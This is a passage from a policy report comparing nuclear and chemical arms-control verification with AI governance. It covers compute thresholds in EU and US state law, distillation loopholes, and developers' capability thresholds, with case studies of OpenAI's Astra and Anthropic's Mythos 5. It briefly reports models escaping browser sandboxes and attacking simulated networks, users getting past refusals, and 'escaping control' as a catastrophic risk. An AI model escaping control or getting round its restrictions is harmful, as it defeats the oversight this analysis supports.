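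Measurements at the test site offered a solution. In the American method, called CORRTEX, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. The speed of the shock wave, together with the properties of the rock, gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. A 150-kiloton test would usually be measured at between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

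Foreign staff had to bring this equipment onto some of the most secret sites in either country. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, helped make this access possible by agreeing with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. The two governments began formal talks in November 1987. In 1988 they held the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each measured an explosion at the other's site.

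The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of those experiments led to ratification. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two sides agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after they signed it. Both countries had promised in 1976 to observe the cap in the meantime.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismologists could reach the same factor of 1.3 without foreign teams at every large test. They would first calibrate the Soviet site with a few explosions whose yield had been measured independently, then measure later tests from a distance. The office also described a way to lower the cap in stages. The countries could start at 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor well, while building a network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons, then lower the cap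 as they learned how well the network worked.

### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, defines toxic chemicals as weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has them in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. This test, known as the general-purpose criterion, was needed because the treaty could not prohibit every toxic substance. It allows a factory to make plastics from a poisonous gas that a government may not put in shells. Because quantities must also fit the purpose, a laboratory could not easily justify a warehouse full of nerve agent as medical research.

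The convention also has three lists, known as schedules, of chemicals for governments and inspectors to monitor. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the convention, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have little or no legitimate use and either a history as weapons or a high potential to become them, such as sarin, ricin and sulfur mustard. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in large quantities. One example in the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* is phosgene, a former chemical weapon that manufacturers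 now use to make plastics. Triethanolamine, an ingredient of many shampoos and household cleaners, is also on Schedule 3 because it can be used to make a mustard gas.

The more common a chemical is in industry, the larger the amount that triggers inspections. *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists these amounts and says that declarations generally start at a tenth of them. Schedule 3 is an exception, with declarations starting at 30 tonnes (UK government, *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals*, 2025).

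| Chemicals at a plant | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, specially marked toxic chemical | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons agents | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals, added together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

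The last row covers plants that make nothing on the lists. Such a plant may still have equipment and staff that could switch to making weapons, so large ones have to report to their governments and accept inspections. The threshold is high enough to exempt small producers.

### How the lists missed Novichok

Soviet scientists developed the nerve agents known as Novichok during the Cold War, but none of the convention's three schedules named them when it came into force in 1997. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but had no information to confirm the published claims. Publications even disagreed on the agents' chemical structures.

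On March 4, 2018, someone used a Novichok agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A second poisoning nearby that June killed one person. In October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed an addition to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, objected and made its own proposal. In November 2019, the convention's members adopted the joint proposal and a reduced version of the Russian one. This was the first change to the convention's lists, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

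The two proposals show the tradeoff between listing too few chemicals and listing too many. The joint proposal described whole families of molecules, which by one count covered about 300 billion possible structures, even without the more complicated variants. Critics warned that some of these chemicals might not be very toxic. Russia's descriptions of the same families covered only seven structures. A broad family makes it harder for a chemist to escape the list by altering a molecule slightly, but it also puts harmless substances under the strictest controls.

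Even the broad version soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. The agent combined features of chemicals that members had just added to Schedule 1, but was not on any of the lists.

Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The general-purpose criterion reduces the harm from gaps in the list, because it bans using any poison to hurt someone, whether or not it is listed. The chemical used in the Salisbury attack was unlisted, so it had escaped the routine declarations and inspections that come with a listing, but using it as a weapon was still illegal.

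The criterion did not ensure that anyone was held accountable for the attacks. After Navalny's poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia to explain what had happened, and Russia replied with documents that did not address their questions. Enforcing a ban defined by purpose still requires evidence of what people did and intended. Inspectors and customs officers also find a general principle hard to apply, which is one reason they prefer lists. Kelle points out that even with a list, deciding whether a molecule belongs to a listed family can require a chemist.

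### What carries over to AI

The dispute over Soviet tests shows the risk of calibrating a proxy in one place and applying it in another. American scientists had a formula for estimating yield from seismic magnitude in Nevada, but it gave badly wrong answers in Kazakhstan. A formula that links training compute to capability could fail in a similar way if analysts fitted it to American models and then applied it to a Chinese developer that used different methods. If that developer got more capability from each FLOP, the formula would make its models look safer than they were.

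AI inspectors could also copy the remedy. Each side might let the other run a full set of tests on one or two of its models, so that both could learn to interpret cheaper measurements made from outside. These visits would be intrusive, like the 1988 experiments, but they would not have to be constant.

A limit on AI training could also shift work elsewhere. After 1963 the nuclear powers concentrated on underground testing, which was still legal. AI companies could similarly put more effort into improving existing models or running them for longer on each problem. Whether this would matter depends on the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Moving nuclear tests underground greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of new warheads. The drafters of an AI agreement need to predict where the restricted work will go and whether it will be less dangerous there.

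The chemical convention is the most useful model for MacAskill's proposal. An agreement could combine a general ban on automating AI research with a list of tasks for auditors to test, such as one based on Epoch AI's list. A company that automated an unlisted task would still break the rule, even if the routine tests missed it.

The convention's phrase about types and quantities could also help in checking the stated purpose of a training run. A company that claims to be training a cancer-screening model should be able to explain the type of data and the amount of compute it uses. Large quantities of computer code in the training data would be hard to reconcile with that claim. The test would be much less useful for a general assistant, because almost any data is consistent with training one.

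AI differs from these older cases partly in speed. Governments took 27 months to list a family of poisons after an attack in an English city. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's AI research to leading about a quarter of it. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would need a much faster procedure for changes, one that a single objecting country could not delay for long.

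Measurement is a deeper problem, because AI capability has no unit comparable to the kiloton. Early nuclear scientists found that "1,000 tons of TNT" was too imprecise, so they redefined the kiloton as a trillion calories of energy. The United States and the Soviet Union could argue about whether a test had released 150 kilotons, but they agreed on what a kiloton was. An AI model's test score depends on the questions, how much help the model gets and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Unlike the yield of a past explosion, it can also change with further training.

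Finally, chemical inspectors can weigh a stockpile and watch its owner destroy it. Replacing it would take ingredients, equipment and time. A trained model is a set of files that people can copy at almost no cost, and each copy works as well as the original. A company could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere, without leaving any shortfall of material for them to detect.

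## Compute thresholds in European and American law

AI capability has no standard unit of measurement, but training compute does, and lawmakers in the European Union and three American states use it to identify the models they consider riskiest. The laws require developers of models above a set threshold to assess them for certain dangers, report serious incidents and document their safety work, but they don't cap compute. Companies can't opt out of these laws as they could a voluntary agreement, so participation is less of a problem within each territory. The laws' definitions still matter for coordination, because anyone drafting an agreement among companies or governments would probably start from them.

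### How to calculate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

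Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so at roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 38% of the American threshold of 10^26.

A second method starts from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second but in practice run at 40% of that speed. The developer would need about 69 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can therefore check its compute figure without seeing the training data.

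The formula covers only the main training run, and developers do a good deal of training afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for which compute to count. The EU counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, according to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

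### The European presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class defined mainly by "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51* (European Commission), regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) calls this an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies made at the time. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold.

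Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or after learning that it will. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used a lot of compute on a method that failed might show that its model is no better than others far below the threshold. The classification stands unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission's guidelines confirm that companies may contest the classification (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

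The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act's criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include compute, the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data. The power to add models is the Act's main protection against under-inclusion, but officials first have to notice the model. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes the Commission as under-resourced.

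Compute determines which models get attention, but not what developers should look for in them. For that, the Commission has a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It names four risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
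- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Meta refused to sign the code but remains bound by the Act.

### One definition in three American states

The 10^26 figure first appeared in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California wrote it into law in September 2025 with SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with nearly the same wording.

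| Law | Model covered | Developers with the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, subject to rebuttal, or designated by the Commission | Any size |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Above 10^26 and over $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total spent on compute for training such models |
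| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) creates two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about the model, report critical safety incidents and not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

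An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The state's expert report had advised against this kind of size test.

California adds the compute used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, as MacAskill's rule would also need to do. But California defines a frontier developer by the compute that the *person* has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads another company's model and fine-tunes it has used little compute itself, so it probably isn't a frontier developer, even if the result is more dangerous than the original.

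The RAISE Act originally used a different test. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a model to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. The cost condition would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. With chips like those in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour but only $97 million at $1.40, at which point the Act would no longer cover the model.

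Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and she signed the amendment the following March, as Pozza, Scott and White recount. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and the text from the New York State Senate (2026) show that the amendment removed the cost condition, which made the law somewhat wider, and the clause on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which made it narrower. The first version had also forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law relies mainly on disclosure and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

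The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two thresholds and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. Like California, Illinois also requires frontier developers with lower revenue to publish basic information and report incidents. The law firm Akerman estimates that the law reaches perhaps a dozen companies, but it goes too far in describing everyone else as exempt.

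All three states also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each might not qualify, even though they would do $2 billion in damage. The definition also does not cover mass unemployment, the concentration of power, or the large-scale manipulation that Europe's code includes.

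The laws' narrow scope and shared wording seem to have helped win support from companies. The shared wording lets a company write one set of documents for all three states. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described the three states as beginning to create "a de facto national framework", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the laws require much less than a limit on development would, so OpenAI's support for them is weak evidence that it would accept such a limit.

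### The federal draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They are seeking comments before formally introducing the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would stop states from regulating AI development for three years and require audits of the largest developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

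The draft largely keeps the states' definitions but adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, who qualify under the state laws through compute alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this threshold among the draft's important adjustments. Under it, a small company that trained a very large model could avoid even the basic duties.

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported in June that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House.

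### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that first took *C* FLOP will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, reproducing it two years later takes 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far below the American threshold and just above the European one. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, it takes 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both. The compute needed would fall below the European threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

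The actual rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling every eight months, or 2.8 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Across that interval, the compute needed for the same capability could fall in two years from 10^26 operations to between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25.

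Those figures rest on models built up to 2023. METR found that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the rate may now be higher. However, METR measured benchmark scores, not the compute needed to reach a fixed level. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the historical gains came from methods that help more at larger scales, and that progress for small models has been much slower than the usual estimates. If that continues, a company with little compute will find it harder to copy a frontier capability than the simple formula suggests.

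Legislators can revise a threshold, but they first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability should fall as efficiency improves. The existing laws lean toward covering the most advanced models. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the European threshold so that it reflects "the state of the art". Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates that keep the state's definition at the frontier, but the legislature would have to vote to change the law.

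A threshold that rises with the frontier stops covering older capabilities. One argument for accepting this is that society adapts. If a capability appears first in a few closely watched models, software companies and health agencies have perhaps a year or two to prepare before it becomes cheap. This argument may hold for cyberattacks, if defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It is less convincing for engineered pathogens, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to produce and distribute, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

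California's legislature acknowledged in its SB 53 findings that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need another law. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead set a much lower compute ceiling from the start.

### What training compute misses

Distillation lets a developer narrow the capability gap with larger models while staying below the compute threshold. By the usual formula, training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If a trillion of those tokens come from a model the size of Llama 3.1, generating them takes another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the European threshold, even though the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do.

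Under the Commission's guidelines, regulators count the original model's compute when they decide whether a distilled model is a general-purpose model. That brings the distilled model under the Act's basic duties, but not necessarily under those for systemic risk.

New York's abandoned clause directly targeted distillation, but it would not have covered this example either. At $2 per chip-hour, the clause's $5 million minimum would buy about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, twice what the small model needs.

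Users can also get more from a model without training it further by using more computation when they run it. They can let it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 5% of independent attempts, and its user can recognize a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The user can now solve the problem reliably, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed.

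The first version of the RAISE Act required developers to test whether a model could become more dangerous when "executed with increased computational resources". The amended law does not list this test among the things a safety plan must cover.

Specialized biology models are a different kind of gap. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and can generate new genetic sequences. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters rather than ordinary text, which took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. They left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data because of the risk of misuse, but another developer might include them.

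Lowering the American threshold wouldn't necessarily cover such a model. The state laws apply only to foundation models, which they define as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that works only with DNA probably doesn't meet that definition, whatever its size. Evo 2 would have crossed the separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the three state laws replaced that threshold.

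### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and only a few that it believed were above 10^26. Both numbers must be higher now, but exact counts are hard to get because leading developers often keep their training compute secret, leaving outsiders to estimate it from a company's hardware, its spending or its models' performance.

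Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). If these forecasts are about right, Europe's fixed threshold could become too wide, putting several hundred models in a class meant for exceptional ones, while also being too narrow to catch newer dangerous models trained with less compute.

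Another option is a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year, a manageable number for regulators, but a dangerous model would drop below the threshold as soon as someone else trained a much bigger one.

### A first filter, not a verdict

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that compute is a good trigger for examining a model more closely, and supporters of compute thresholds don't claim that it measures danger. Training any model requires compute. Developers can estimate the amount in advance and express it as one number, which others can verify afterwards. Because very large training runs cost many millions of dollars, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

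Few other measures have these advantages. California's yearly review must favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can't run capability tests before training, and risk estimates are neither simple nor easy to verify.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size, and governments gave little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. She calls the thresholds shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk. If governments use them anyway, she wants them updated as the field changes and included in a broader index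 of risk.

A moving threshold would address some of the erosion but would be less predictable. If the threshold depends on what other companies have recently trained, a developer planning a six-month run can't be sure whether the run will exceed it. A broader index would be harder for outsiders to check, because someone has to choose and weight the measures.

The reply that compute is only a first filter answers half of Hooker's criticism. Including a harmless model is tolerable because its developer only has to do some tests and paperwork, and in Europe can contest the classification. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, however good the tests are. The Commission can designate such a model, which partly solves the problem in Europe, but the definitions in the state laws include no equivalent. An agreement that used compute as its filter would need someone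 with the authority and staff to examine models below the threshold.

### Regulating the developer

LexisNexis mentions governance focused on developers as one alternative. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would select companies by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development, and regulate how those companies manage risk across all their work. A regulator wouldn't need to decide whether each new model crossed a threshold. It could also examine what model-by-model rules handle badly, such as distilled versions, heavy computation at the time of use and systems a company uses only internally.

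The revenue tests in the state laws work differently from this approach, despite the resemblance. SB 53's test exempts companies with lower revenue from the law's fullest duties, but it doesn't bring any more models under the law. A large developer's safety plan has to cover only its *frontier models*, meaning those above 10^26 FLOP. If the same company builds a small distilled model with similar abilities, the plan doesn't have to cover it.

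Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP. It would have only the lighter duties in California, and possibly none under the federal draft. Spending is a better guide. New York's original test, based on what a company had spent on compute for training frontier models, would have covered the start-up once that spending passed $100 million.

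But a spending test, like a compute threshold, misses capable models once they become cheap to build. A company that distills a leading developer's model, or fine-tunes one it has downloaded, may spend very little. Selecting by developer works best while the most dangerous systems come from a few rich companies, and a regulator would still need some way to find dangerous systems built by others.

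## Developers' capability thresholds, and what happened when models reached them

A compute threshold picks out models before anyone knows what they can do. Someone then has to find out which of them are dangerous, and so far developers have mostly done this themselves, under their own rules. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At the 2024 Seoul summit, other companies promised to publish thresholds too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

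The rules have an if-then form. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might have to block such requests with filters and protect the model against theft before going further. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies include promises to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

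A capability threshold can cover a small distilled model that a compute threshold would miss, and leave out a huge model that can't do anything dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, according to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal duties.

### What the thresholds require

The table summarizes thresholds from OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and Google DeepMind (revised September 2025). Several refer to uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with the other resources available to them.

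| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices "meaningful" help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human involved | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale |
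| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold of its own | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Progress speeds up substantially, or AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI |

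None of the companies gives a number for "meaningful" or "significant" help with weapons. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 0.1% to 0.3%. That triples the chance, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. How much this matters depends largely on how many people try, which no test of the model can measure.

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help its model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world where the best AI models are those of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a developer can't dismiss its model's uplift by pointing out that a rival's model is just as helpful.

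Anthropic and OpenAI both set numerical thresholds for AI research, but the numbers are far apart. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of improvement in one year. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would put the company roughly at its threshold, while Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7 times would put it just below. Both estimates are less than half the speedup that OpenAI's Critical level requires. Two companies could therefore have equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to act.

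Developers also choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and if tests can measure it. The testing requirement is practical, but it excludes any danger that nobody has a good test for. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because it can't fully study the subject without classified information. It also counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the American state laws start at more than 50 people or $1 billion.

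### Who decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence using what the company's Preparedness Framework calls "holistic judgment" and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls this arrangement "underspecified" and not much of a commitment.

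Anthropic relies on judgment even more openly. In its current policy, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

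A threshold set at a fixed test score would be easier to enforce, but tests quickly become too easy for new models. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and another OpenAI model scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A treaty that named a test and a score might need a new test within a year.

### From ChatGPT agent to Astra

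OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach High capability in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice create a weapon. In effect, OpenAI required safeguards once it could no longer rule out the capability. This is safer than waiting for proof, but it will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

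OpenAI did the same with cyber capability. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser's security restrictions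 and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but restricted its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported the plan two days earlier. In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a user who made 20 would still have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses other programs to screen requests and monitor suspicious accounts.

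The release is some evidence that developers can restrict a dangerous capability and keep most of a model's benefits. Most customers got a stronger general model without its most dangerous cyber skills. However, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. The full capability also remains inside the company, where it could be stolen or misused.

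It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the framework, it must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after a security incident in July, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. These delays set OpenAI back, so the threshold had some force. But the company defined adequate safeguards while preparing to release the model, and then decided for itself that it had them. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

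### Mythos 5 and the meaning of significant help

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The two statements are compatible because that threshold requires more than significant help. In Anthropic's policy, a model crosses it by functionally replacing scarce experts, of whom there might be hundreds in the world. The model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to design and use a new weapon, capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting one of those experts. A model that saved the team a year of work would fall below the threshold if the team still needed such an expert.

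Anthropic focuses on replacing experts because it considers their scarcity the main barrier to developing such weapons. But a large amount of help to a capable team could also raise the risk, even if the team still had to find an expert. Anthropic revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern" on May 26, about two weeks before it published its judgment on Mythos 5. The revision may well have been an improvement, but under an agreement between rivals, a company probably shouldn't be able to redefine a threshold just before applying it to its own model.

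### What a trial with 153 novices found

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare how they do. The research group Active Site ran such a trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represent much of the work of producing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

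In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about four-fifths to nearly tripling it. The researchers also combined results from the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is compatible with AI reducing a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them.

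Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the researchers had. Such trials take months, and developers have since released much stronger models. The results are also of little use for assessing Mythos 5, because Anthropic was concerned there about well-resourced teams, not novices. A developer that must decide on a release within weeks will usually have to rely on written tests and expert opinion.

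### Why tests can understate ability

Cyber skills are easier to test because the whole task can take place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. An early version of Mythos later completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could do the same to a well-guarded company.

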